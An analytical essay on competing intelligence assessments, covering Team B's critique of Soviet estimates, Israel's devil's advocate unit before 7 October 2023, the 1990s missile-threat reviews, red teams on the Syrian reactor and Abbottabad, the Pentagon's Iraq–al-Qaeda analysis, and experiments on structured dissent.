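Accuracy mattered because a missile in a hardened silo can survive all but a close hit. The usual measure is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. In 1974 the Soviet Union began to deploy ICBMs that carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target. American agencies thought these missiles had a circular error probable no better than about 470 metres. Team B's accuracy panel thought they were more accurate. The agencies disputed this at first, but the figure in NIEs after 1976 was generally about 400 metres.

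Soviet records later showed that the figure was between 650 and 700 metres. Pavel Podvig (2008) reported this in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, now at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The original official figure had made the missiles look more dangerous than they were, and the revision increased the error.

A standard formula shows how much such errors matter. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *R*, and its misses scatter evenly in all directions, its chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at is:

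1 − 0.5^((*R* / circular error probable)²)

Suppose that *R* is 350 metres, and that an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. Ignoring missiles that fail and any interference between the two explosions, the chances are:

| Circular error probable | One warhead | Two warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 700 metres (Soviet records) | 16% | 29% |
| 470 metres (official view in 1974) | 32% | 54% |
| 400 metres (official view after 1976) | 41% | 65% |
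| 250 metres | 74% | 93% |

The revision from 470 to 400 metres therefore raises the chance by 11 percentage points, and the original figure was already 25 points too high. Podvig did not think the revision alone fundamentally changed the picture.

The agencies made a more serious mistake afterwards. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the same missiles. American analysts apparently mistook them for a new generation that they had not expected until the 1980s, and estimated their circular error probable at 220–280 metres. Soviet planners put it at 350–400 metres. In the example above, the American estimate gives roughly a 93% chance of destroying a silo, and the Soviet estimate roughly 65%.

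These estimates supported the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all American land-based missiles. In 1981 the agencies thought such a strike could already destroy 75–80% of them. Podvig calculates that Soviet forces barely reached that ability in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

It is hard to say how far Team B was responsible for the change to 400 metres. Podvig describes it as following the panel's challenge, while Garthoff says that when later NIEs moved toward Team B's views, the reason was new evidence, not Team B's arguments. The Senate committee had praised the technical panels for their constructive exchanges with officials, but one of those panels was wrong on this question. The committee could not have known this in 1978, and it had deliberately not tried to judge which side's estimates were correct.

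### Bombers, submarines and the Soviet economy

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also considerably overestimated the bomber's range. The range was part of an older dispute over whether the Backfire threatened the United States, as the Air Force believed, or mainly Europe and Asia, as the CIA did. The Soviet Union eventually used it for missions near its own borders, which supports the CIA's view.

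Garthoff lists several other threats that never appeared. Team B predicted a mobile system for shooting down ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union did not field one. It criticised the NIE's drafters for expecting the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, to remain a small programme, but the Soviet Union deployed none. Team B saw no sign that the needs of the civilian economy were holding back Soviet strategic forces, and thought this unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending and did not speed it up again for nine years.

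Team B's worst reasoning concerned submarines. American missile submarines were valuable because they were hard to find, and the panel worried that the Soviet Union might be developing a way to detect them without listening for sound. American intelligence had no information about such a system. Team B considered this lack of evidence ominous, when it should have been mildly reassuring. The CIA later made the same mistake about Iraq, when it treated the inspectors' fruitless searches as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons well.

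Garthoff took part in the arms control debates of the period and is plainly hostile to Team B, so his claim that virtually all its criticisms proved wrong needs independent support. Soviet records support it on missile accuracy and the SS-16. Team B's Backfire forecast was also specific enough to check against the number of bombers built.

### Did the Soviet Union expect to win a nuclear war?

Team B's main argument concerned Soviet intentions, which are harder to check. The panel believed Soviet leaders had concluded they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were trying to gain as much superiority as possible. It also warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

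Podvig found strong evidence against the idea that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States by striking first, and he concluded that it probably never tried to acquire that capability. Around 1970 Soviet military and industrial leaders argued so fiercely over strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". They decided to put their new missiles in hardened silos that could survive an attack, which matters most to a country planning to retaliate.

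Former Soviet officials told American interviewers much the same. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, virtually all the interviewees thought at the time that the United States was preparing to strike first. Retired officials have a reason to describe their old plans as defensive, and Podvig looked for documents partly because he thought such testimony needed corroboration. The documents are better evidence of what Soviet missiles could do than of what Soviet leaders wanted, since a government can want weapons it can't yet build. For example, better accuracy was a main goal of the upgrade that began in the late 1970s.

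Team B still has defenders, including one quoted in Wikipedia's article *Team B* who admits that the report contained mistakes but says Russian sources have shown that Team B was right on all the key issues. This claim is most plausible for military doctrine. Soviet officers did write about how to prevail if a nuclear war came, and the official NIE accepted something close to this in 1976. But Team B also suggested that within ten years Soviet leaders might feel strong enough to challenge the West directly, and ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was instead proposing radical disarmament.

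### The Senate's verdict

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It considered outside review of the NIEs legitimate and desirable, and thought Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it said the objectives panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and that the choice of members had settled the panel's conclusion in advance. The committee also complained that the panel spent much of its effort attacking old NIEs when it was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the new one. Pipes replied that every official he had asked had left the scope of the work to him.

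The committee also found the NIE's discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful, and thought that both documents paid too much attention to military hardware. It recommended that the government continue to commission outside critiques, but from groups with a broad range of views and under closer supervision.

Three senators added their own opinions. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an attempt to force a bleaker estimate. He pointed out that the agencies could already express disagreement through dissents, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 NIE than either the CIA or the State Department.

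Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the one-sided membership made sense. If the purpose was to find out why earlier NIEs had been too complacent, the obvious people to ask were those who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap.

Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of two estimates without asking which one was right. He had a point, but that would have been hard to determine in 1978 because the Soviet records that settled the question of missile accuracy became available only decades later.

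### The case for Team B

Pipes argued that analysts cannot describe what weapons can do without assuming something about what they are for. His example was a man buying a knife. The knife can do the same things whether he is a chef or the leader of a street gang, but the purchase means something different in each case. An analyst can work out a stranger's purpose by studying the stranger, or by asking what the analyst would do in his place. Pipes called the second method "mirror-imaging" and accused the CIA of relying on it.

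In his view, American analysts believed that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence and assumed that Soviet leaders believed it too. They therefore ignored Soviet military journals, which discussed winning a nuclear war. He also blamed the Nixon administration, which had wanted good relations with Moscow and pressed the agencies to write about hardware and leave out political judgements. Analysts made those judgements anyway, without stating them.

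The failed forecasts of the 1960s support this argument, because a hidden assumption about Soviet aims made them much too low. Analysts expected Soviet leaders to follow a theory of deterrence that the United States did not follow itself. This differs somewhat from the mistake Pipes described. If analysts had simply expected the Soviet Union to copy American behaviour, they would have predicted more than 1,000 missiles and come much closer.

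Mirror-imaging can also make a threat look too large. In 1954, analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 850 refuelling aircraft by 1959 so that its bombers could reach America. They assumed that it shared the American priority of intercontinental bombing. The Soviet Union never acquired more than about 70 of these aircraft. Its leaders cared more about nearby targets in Europe and Asia. Pipes was right that analysts needed to understand how Soviet leaders thought, but this did not show that the threat was greater than the NIEs supposed.

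### Critics and the longer history

Team B's critics consider the exercise a political attack on détente. Garthoff calls Anne Cahn's *Killing Detente* (1998) an excellent in-depth review of the episode, and its subtitle, *The Right Attacks the CIA*, strongly suggests that she shares the critics' view. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes a passage that makes the same case, whose author calls the panel's members "all hard-liners", describes the leaks as a failed attempt to influence the 1976 election, and argues that the reports became the intellectual basis for the American arms build-up of the 1980s.

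The evidence about membership is good, and defenders such as Moynihan hardly disputed it. The claim about the build-up is weaker. Officials and politicians did adopt ideas like Team B's, and Moynihan observed in 1978 that its views had gone from heresy to respectability in little more than a year. But Wohlstetter, the military agencies and several members of the panel had argued for similar views before 1976 and would probably have continued without the exercise.

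Pulcini agrees that the exercise was politicised, but treats it as one episode in a dispute dating back to the 1960s. As the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missile numbers, policymakers wanted to know about the quality of its weapons and its leaders' intentions. Satellites were much better at counting missiles than at answering those questions. In 1966 a senior State Department official proposed asking a group of inside and outside experts to reconsider Soviet intentions. A White House aide dismissed the idea because an outside panel in 1957 had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear strength.

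The argument intensified in 1969 over the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM. Richard Nixon's administration wanted to justify a missile defence system, and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that the SS-9 carried or would soon carry several independently aimed warheads. The Office of National Estimates, which then drafted the NIEs, insisted that the missile was not intended to carry them. Laird complained that the office's habit of seeking consensus deprived policymakers of alternative views. Podvig later published Soviet figures that list one warhead on each SS-9, so the office was right in this dispute with the officials who demanded more competition.

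Colby abolished the office in 1973 and gave its work to individual national intelligence officers, partly to make room for dissent. After Team B, the Carter administration disbanded the advisory board and created the National Intelligence Council, which still produces NIEs. According to Pulcini, Team B's bias prevented the government from repeating the experiment, although officials seriously considered adopting some of its methods.

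### One exercise without a control

Nobody knows what the 1976 NIE would have looked like without Team B. New intelligence was arriving, the military agencies were already pressing for a more alarming estimate, and the drafters knew their work was under political attack. To measure the effect of the outside panels, someone would have had to take a set of similar estimates and assign competing teams to a random subset.

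The comparison between the three panels is not a fair test either. The technical panels got along better with officials, but they had narrower questions as well as different members, so it's impossible to tell which was the reason. A balanced panel on Soviet intentions might also have ended in deadlock.

The objectives panel's membership affects how much a reader should have learned from its verdict. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the NIE understates the threat. A panel of hard-liners might report an understatement 95% of the time when there is one and 90% of the time when there isn't. Its reporting one should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 51%. If a mixed panel would report an understatement 70% of the time when there is one and 30% when there isn't, the same verdict should raise the estimate to 70%.

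A one-sided panel can still be useful, because readers can examine its arguments and evidence for themselves. This is the best version of Moynihan's defence, but it holds only if readers have the time and knowledge to do so and understand that the panel's conclusion is worth very little on its own. Newspaper readers in December 1976 got the conclusion with hardly any of the evidence.

Choosing critics to correct a known error also assumes that analysts are still making it. In 1964, a panel of hard-liners would probably have improved the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, which were too low. By 1976 the numbers were well known from satellites, and the serious errors were overestimates of the missiles' accuracy. Team B's sponsors were trying to correct the mistakes of the 1960s, much as the analysts who overestimated Iraq's weapons in 2002 were determined not to underestimate them again.

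## What other forms have competing assessments taken, and how did they do?

Team B was one form of competing assessment. Governments have also created permanent units to argue against their own analysts, appointed outside commissions to review finished estimates, and asked small red teams to attack a single conclusion. Officials who disliked the agencies' view have sometimes had their own staff write a rival one. The results have varied. Red teams helped two American presidents a little, an Israeli unit gave a broadly correct warning that had no effect, and a Pentagon group gave its superiors a worse account than the one they already had.

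### Israel's devil's advocate

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose military intelligence directorate had been confident that Egypt would not attack. Many Israelis blamed the directorate's dominance over national estimates. According to Bar's *7 October* (2024), the government responded by setting up analytic departments in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and the Shin Bet, the domestic one, and letting them send their own estimates straight to political leaders. In 1974 the directorate also created a department to contradict its own assessments. Al Majalla gives the department's Aramaic nickname as "Ifha Mistabra", meaning "the opposite turned out to be true".

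William Colby, then head of the CIA, wanted something similar for the United States after the same war. Officials never decided to create the unit or even a procedure for it, according to the CIA journal article *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*.

In September 2023, most of Israel's army and government believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted to keep things quiet. The head of the Israeli unit argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation to stop two changes: Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. He wrote this to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and repeated it at the annual strategic assessment meeting and again on the 27th in front of the head of military intelligence (The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's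 Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*). On 7 October Hamas attacked and killed about 1,200 people.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote that December, when he had every reason to stress that he had been right. Even so, he had put his argument in writing before the attack, and it contradicted the most important assumption. But "a confrontation" could have meant rocket fire. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army's own inquiries found nobody at any level had seriously considered a mass invasion. A warrant officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas was ready for a large surprise assault. The army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, honoured the officer in October 2026 (JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026)). A commander who took both warnings seriously would have known roughly what Hamas wanted and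 what it could do.

The devil's advocate unit had little standing by then. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* says it had only a handful of staff. Bar adds that its commander held a lower rank than before, and that the other services had drifted back into agreement with Military Intelligence. The unit was also part of the directorate it was supposed to criticise.

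Readers also knew that the author's job was to disagree, which made his warning weaker evidence than the same warning from an analyst with no assigned side. That was a fair reason to doubt that an attack was coming, but not to do nothing. Suppose that keeping extra troops on the border for a month costs 1% of the losses they would prevent if an attack came. The troops are worth sending whenever the chance of an attack that month is above 1%, so even a warning from a unit that is right only once in fifty times would justify sending them. But false alarms also make later warnings harder to believe, as happened in the autumn of 1973 after Israel had raised its readiness that spring against an attack that did not come.

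An expert committee appointed by Zamir found that the army had "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack and failed to act on the warning. The committee called the failure long-standing and systemic (TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*). Roni Numa, a reserve general who led an inquiry into Hamas's invasion plan, said the army had held the plan for years without realising that it did not understand Hamas (Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*).

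The army closed its inquiries on 4 October 2026, having investigated only itself. Benjamin Netanyahu's government had refused to set up a state commission, whose members the Supreme Court would have chosen. The unit's notes reportedly went to politicians as well as generals. The army's inquiries therefore leave a large gap if *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) is right that political leaders' priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings.

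Ben Kimon's *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (2026) reports that Military Intelligence has since begun moving its work closer to the battlefield and trying to overcome the arrogance behind the failure. Requiring commanders to answer the devil's advocate in writing would address what happened in September 2023 more directly.

### The 1995 missile estimate

An outside commission has more freedom than a unit of this kind because its members' careers don't depend on the people they criticise. In the late 1990s, the United States appointed two such groups to examine the same question, and they reached quite different conclusions.

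In November 1995 an NIE judged that no country except the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada in the next 15 years. Some members of Congress who wanted a national missile defence built soon suspected that the Clinton administration had influenced the estimate to justify waiting (Arms Control Association). The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, instead criticised the drafters for wording their main judgement with complete certainty, which the estimate's own caveats and gaps in intelligence did not support (GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996)).

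Congress ordered an independent review, and John Deutch, then head of the agencies, asked one of his predecessors, Robert Gates, to chair it. Deutch appointed six other members, including the physicist Sidney Drell and several former defence and diplomatic officials. The panel was critical of the agencies' work even though Deutch had chosen its members.

The panel's report, published as CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), rejected the charge of politicisation and called unsupported accusations of this kind irresponsible. But it described the estimate as "politically naive". Senior managers had not told the analysts how controversial the subject was, and the drafters had finished in a hurry after months of delay. The drafters had also looked only at threats to North America, although Space Command, one of the two military bodies that asked for the estimate, wanted to know about threats to allies and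 troops abroad as well. They gave little thought to Alaska and Hawaii, which the panel called "foolish from every possible perspective".

The panel nevertheless accepted the main conclusion and thought the evidence for it was stronger than the drafters had shown. China had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its intercontinental missiles. Any country that wanted such a missile would have to flight-test it, which usually took several years. At a Senate hearing, Gates singled out the analysis of North Korea as "very strong" (Acronym Institute).

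The panel did find one serious inconsistency in the analysts' reasoning. They had largely ignored hostile states' motives for building intercontinental missiles because they thought such missiles were technically out of reach for now. Yet they agreed that an enemy could fire a cruise missile from a ship near the coast, and dismissed this threat because they saw no motive for it. The panel wanted a permanent red team of inventive engineers to look for ways a missile threat could emerge before 2010 that the agencies had not considered.

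### The Rumsfeld Commission

Congress had also created a nine-member commission to reassess the missile threat. Republican leaders chose six members and Democratic leaders three. The chairman was Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who later held the post again. The members included Paul Wolfowitz, who supported missile defence, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long criticised it. The commissioners had broad access to classified material and reached their conclusions unanimously.

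In July 1998 the commission reported that North Korea and Iran could each threaten the United States with a ballistic missile within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. It said the United States might be unaware of such a decision for several of those years.

The commission had a different task from the drafters in 1995. Congress told it to assess the existing and emerging missile threat. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured missile defence, complained in *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment* that the administration had framed the earlier question to get a reassuring answer. The Gates panel found no evidence of political manipulation but agreed that the question had been too narrow.

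Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the questions are separated. Suppose that North Korea could build the missile within five years of deciding to, and that there is a 3% chance each year that it decides. It will then have the missile within 15 years only if it decides in the first ten, and the chance of that is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Under these assumptions, the commission is right that the missile could arrive five years after a decision. An estimate that the missile probably won't arrive within 15 years is also right, but an estimate that it certainly won't is wrong.

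On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. American intelligence had expected the rocket but not its third stage. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the launch made the commission look prophetic. The following year's NIE was more pessimistic and dropped the assumption that new missile powers would rely on long test programmes. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* reports this change with approval. Also in 1999, Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

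North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, which was 22 years after the original estimate and seven years after the end of the period it covered. The estimate's central judgement about North Korea was therefore correct, even though the auditors were right that the estimate overstated the certainty of its judgements. The commission's five-year warning is almost impossible to score, because nobody outside North Korea knows when its leaders decided to build such a missile. If they had already decided in 1998, the warning was about 14 years too early. But the country launched no long-range missiles between 1999 and 2005, so a defender can say that the five years began much later.

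The commission's supporters were closer to the truth about testing than the Gates panel, which had expected it to take years. In November 2017, less than five months after its first intercontinental test, North Korea tested a larger missile that appeared able to reach the whole United States, and Kim Jong Un declared his nuclear force complete. But the panel was right that a country would test such a missile before relying on it. Iran and Iraq, the commission's other two examples, had still not tested one.

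Both groups were useful. The Gates panel judged the likely date better and found faults in the estimate, while the Rumsfeld Commission pointed out possibilities that the drafters had neglected. Politicians then treated a statement about what North Korea could do as a forecast of what it would do.

### The Syrian reactor

In the spring of 2007 Israeli officials showed the White House photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. The building appeared to contain a reactor like the one North Korea used to make plutonium. American agencies had good reason to be careful, because they had recently been wrong about Iraq after trusting a source they could not question.

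According to officials' later accounts, the CIA asked analysts who had not worked on the case to examine the evidence and look for other explanations of the building. They found none that fitted nearly as well. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, told President Bush that the agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel destroyed the building in September, and in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that it had very likely been a reactor.

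A red team's agreement with the original analysts is still informative if the team would probably have found an alternative had there been one. Suppose the analysts are 80% sure that the building is a reactor. If it is not, the red team has an 80% chance of finding a convincing alternative. If it is, the team has a 10% chance of wrongly finding one. When the team finds nothing, the probability of a reactor rises to (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 95%. In the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes, a team with the same instructions would have had a good chance of finding the Nasser 81 rocket, whose dimensions were already on file.

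The red team could not settle what the reactor was for. "Low confidence" was an unhelpful answer because it described the evidence without giving a probability. The reactor was probably meant to make plutonium, since the building had no obvious connection to an electricity grid, although nobody had found the rest of a weapons programme. Still, Bush received separate judgements about the building and its purpose, so he could accept one without the other. In his memoir he wrote that he could not justify an attack unless the agencies told him it was a weapons programme.

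### The compound in Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had found the compound by following a man they believed had once been bin Laden's courier. Much of the evidence also fit a different terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse.

The question of whether bin Laden was in the compound came up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team put the probability as high as 95%, while Michael Morell, one of the agency's most senior officials, said 60%. Most estimates seemed to be about 80%, and a few were as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about even. He ordered the raid anyway, and American commandos found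 bin Laden there and killed him.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that Obama should have combined the numbers. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red and in the other 80%, and nobody knows which is which. The chance of drawing a red marble is then 60%, since each urn is equally likely:

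0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

Anyone who calls the chance 50% is implicitly giving more weight to the first urn. If there is reason to think the higher figure is twice as credible, it should get twice the weight, which gives 67%.

The same method gives an average of 69% for four of the estimates Obama heard (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%). His advisers disagreed, but that did not mean they knew nothing. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that Obama leaned towards caution or fell back on "fifty-fifty", as people often do when a question seems complicated. They think caution should affect the decision to act, not the probability, so a president who fears a failed raid can demand a higher probability before ordering one but should not lower his estimate.

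They would give the lowest figure less weight because it came from a red team told to question the evidence. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. Some people also thought the leader of the CIA team, who gave the highest figure, had become too attached to his theory. Leaving out both figures gives an average of 70%, almost the same as the simple average.

The red team's 40% deserved to be heavily discounted if its members were arguing a case, but if they had looked hard for other explanations and then given their honest opinion, it deserved as much weight as anyone else's estimate. A government can avoid this ambiguity by asking a red team first for its best counter-arguments and then, separately, for the probability its members actually believe.

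Averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell thought this was true in Abbottabad, and put the disagreement down to past experience. He himself was wary because he had worked on Iraq's supposed weapons. When people have seen different evidence, the average can be badly wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example in which two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The first discovery multiplied the odds by about 8.1 and the second by about 12.7. If they are independent signs of an attack, someone who knows both should calculate:

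1/19 × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4

Odds of 5.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 84%, more than twice the average of the two estimates. Arms imports and exercises often occur together, so the correct probability would be somewhat lower. But a decision-maker with two assessments based on different evidence should have the analysts share that evidence before combining the assessments.

Obama could reasonably have gone below 69% if he thought his advisers were generally overconfident, as many of the officials in Friedman's later survey were. But averages of several people's forecasts tend to be too cautious, which is a reason to go above 69%. Bin Laden's presence doesn't show whether 69% was too high or too low, because it would have been unsurprising at either 50% or 69%. The difference between those estimates also didn't change the decision, since Obama was willing to act at even odds.

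Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given him a single probability and told him how much it was likely to change if he waited for more intelligence. Waiting might be worth the risk of a leak if another month of surveillance could raise the probability to 95% or lower it to 40%, but there was little reason to delay if it would barely change. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman likewise recommended a weighted average with a clear statement of confidence. For choosing between actions, a single estimate presented this way is better than a list of conflicting numbers. The reasons for the disagreement are still worth a few lines, because they show what to look for in the next month of surveillance.

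### The Pentagon's rival analysis

In January 2002 Wolfowitz, by then deputy secretary of defence, asked Douglas Feith's policy office at the Pentagon to examine links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. A small staff that included intelligence analysts on loan searched the agencies' reports for connections but collected no intelligence of its own. In July one of the analysts wrote a paper called "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case".

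The intelligence agencies had a chance to object to the policy staff's paper. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviewed its 26 points in August and disagreed with more than half. The staff briefed George Tenet, the head of the agencies, who called the presentation useful but later said he had only wanted to end the meeting politely. On 20 August the two sides debated their differences. CIA analysts made minor changes to their own report and offered to record the policy staff's disagreements in footnotes. The policy staff declined, saying it was not their office's role to footnote an intelligence report.

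In September the staff briefed the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff without telling Tenet. They described a "mature symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They also listed a "known contact" in Prague in April 2001 between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the 11 September hijackers. The agencies thought nobody could verify that this meeting had happened. On one slide, the staff accused the agencies of "fundamental problems" in how they assessed the evidence, but the agencies had no opportunity to reply.

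Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting Inspector General, presented his findings in February 2007 at a hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). He found nothing illegal or unauthorised, but he called some of the policy officials' work "inappropriate" because it did not clearly show where it differed from the agencies' consensus. He did not object to the officials holding a different view, but he thought they needed to tell decision-makers that the intelligence agencies disagreed.

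Senator Carl Levin called the findings a "devastating condemnation". The Pentagon's own news story, DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007), opened by saying that the work had been legal and authorised. The policy office had already sent the Inspector General a long rebuttal with a section on the draft's "key errors" (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007)). The office's defenders had one good argument, that its challenge made the agencies re-examine their intelligence. Senator James Inhofe pointed out that some analysts had found reports they had previously missed. Gimble agreed that the CIA had gone back over its material, but understood that the resulting changes were minor.

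The group's conclusions turned out to be wrong. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that it had found contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda but no evidence that they became an operational partnership. The Czech intelligence service, the source of the Prague story, abandoned it in 2006.

The group was independent of the agencies but not of the officials who wanted an answer. Its analysts also used the same reports as the agencies, and reached a stronger conclusion by reading weak sources more generously. A White House official who heard that two offices had found links between Iraq and al-Qaeda therefore had little more evidence than if only one had.

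### The legal duty to consider alternatives

Congress had made competing analysis a legal requirement by the time Gimble reported. Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* requires the Director of National Intelligence to set up a process and assign a person or office to ensure that agencies carry out alternative analysis (also called red-team analysis) "as appropriate". A related provision, now in the U.S. Code, requires a person or office to check whether finished reports include alternative analyses where appropriate, and to survey agency staff every year about analytic objectivity.

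These are fairly weak duties. "As appropriate" lets officials decide which judgements to re-examine, and they may see the least need to re-examine the ones they are surest of. Section 1017 does not require outsiders to do the work or the president to see the result. An agency can comply by having the original drafters add a page on other explanations. That can be worth doing, and the 2007 Iran estimate had such an annex, but it is not a competing assessment because the same people write both.

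### Betts's objections

In 1978, the political scientist Richard Betts wrote that he expected such reforms to disappoint because most remedies create new problems. E-International Relations summarises his argument as a set of paradoxes that keep governments from eliminating intelligence failures. Leaders soon learn to discount a devil's advocate because they know dissent is part of the job. If they receive several competing estimates, they can choose the one that supports what they already wanted to do, and they have little time to read any of them. Betts thought that major failures usually happen when leaders dismiss a correct warning, not when analysts overlook the facts, and leaders can dismiss a second report too.

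During the Vietnam War, officials under Lyndon Johnson regularly let George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalation, make his case, which let them feel they had heard the other side. Israel's experience in 2023 fits the objection about routine dissent very well. The Pentagon group fits the objection about choice, since senior officials publicly used its view of Iraq and al-Qaeda when the agencies' view was less helpful to them. The politics of the missile estimate were similar, since Congress got a second review from people it had selected and acted on that review.

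Syria and Abbottabad are harder for Betts to explain. In both cases senior officials wanted the evidence challenged before a decision they had to make within months. The teams had one narrow question and then disbanded, so nobody had time to get tired of them. This suggests that a challenge works better when a leader asks for it than when it is scheduled, though two cases are weak evidence, and officials are more likely to describe their successes in memoirs than their failures. Relying on leaders to ask also leaves a gap, because they rarely request a challenge to something they feel sure of, and nobody in Israel's government requested one about Hamas.

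Each objection suggests a change in design. If a permanent unit gave probabilities and someone scored them against what happened, leaders could judge its warnings by its record instead of its reputation. Leaders would find it harder to pick a favourite if the rival teams had to agree on a short statement of what they disagreed about and why. Leaders could still ignore a warning after either change, but they would have to do so knowingly.

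The table compares the cases. Balance here means whether the members or their instructions favoured one answer.

| Case | Independence | Balance | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's devil's advocate, 2023 | Low, as part of the directorate it criticised | Assigned to disagree | Inside Military Intelligence; notes reached senior leaders | Right that Hamas would soon act; leaders did not act on it |
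| Gates panel, 1996 | Fairly high, though the head of the agencies chose it | Mixed | The estimate and its supporting papers | Right about the date; did not end the dispute |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | High from the agencies, lower from Congress | Mixed, with a Republican majority | Broad classified access | Right about surprise, too early if read as a forecast; very influential |
| Syrian red team, 2007 | Separate analysts in the same agency | Told to find another explanation | Same evidence as the first team | Confirmed a correct judgement |
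| Abbottabad red team, 2011 | Separate analysts within the government | Told to doubt the evidence | Same evidence as the others | Gave the lowest probability; the raid went ahead and bin Laden was there |
| Pentagon policy group, 2002 | High from the agencies, none from policymakers | Looked for links | The agencies' reports | Wrong; reached the White House without the agencies' objections |

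## Do structured dissent and second opinions improve judgement in experiments?

Researchers can test structured dissent by giving the same problem to many groups, making some of them argue about it and comparing the results, which isn't possible for a historical case like the 1976 Team B exercise. The participants have been students, managers and a few intelligence analysts. The experiments strongly support training forecasters and averaging separate opinions. Support for devil's advocates is weaker, and there is hardly any for analysis of competing hypotheses, one of the best-known methods that intelligence agencies teach.

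### Devil's advocates in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, small groups recommend a strategy for a company and judges rate the recommendations. Some groups use the consensus method, talking until everyone accepts a plan. Others use devil's advocacy, in which half the group draws up a plan and the other half attacks it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

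David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the three methods in a 1986 study. Groups that used either form of structured argument made better recommendations than consensus groups, although the consensus groups were happier with the experience. To find out why the recommendations differed, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's recommendations with those of its own members. Groups that used structured argument did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

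Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it. But Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe the usual comparison as one with "expert-based approaches", in which a group receives advice that nobody challenges. Several agencies argue over a National Intelligence Estimate before anyone approves it, so a devil's advocate would probably add less there than in those experiments.

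The studies disagree about which form of argument works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro divided 25 groups between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found that dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning in a business game than either devil's advocacy or consensus.

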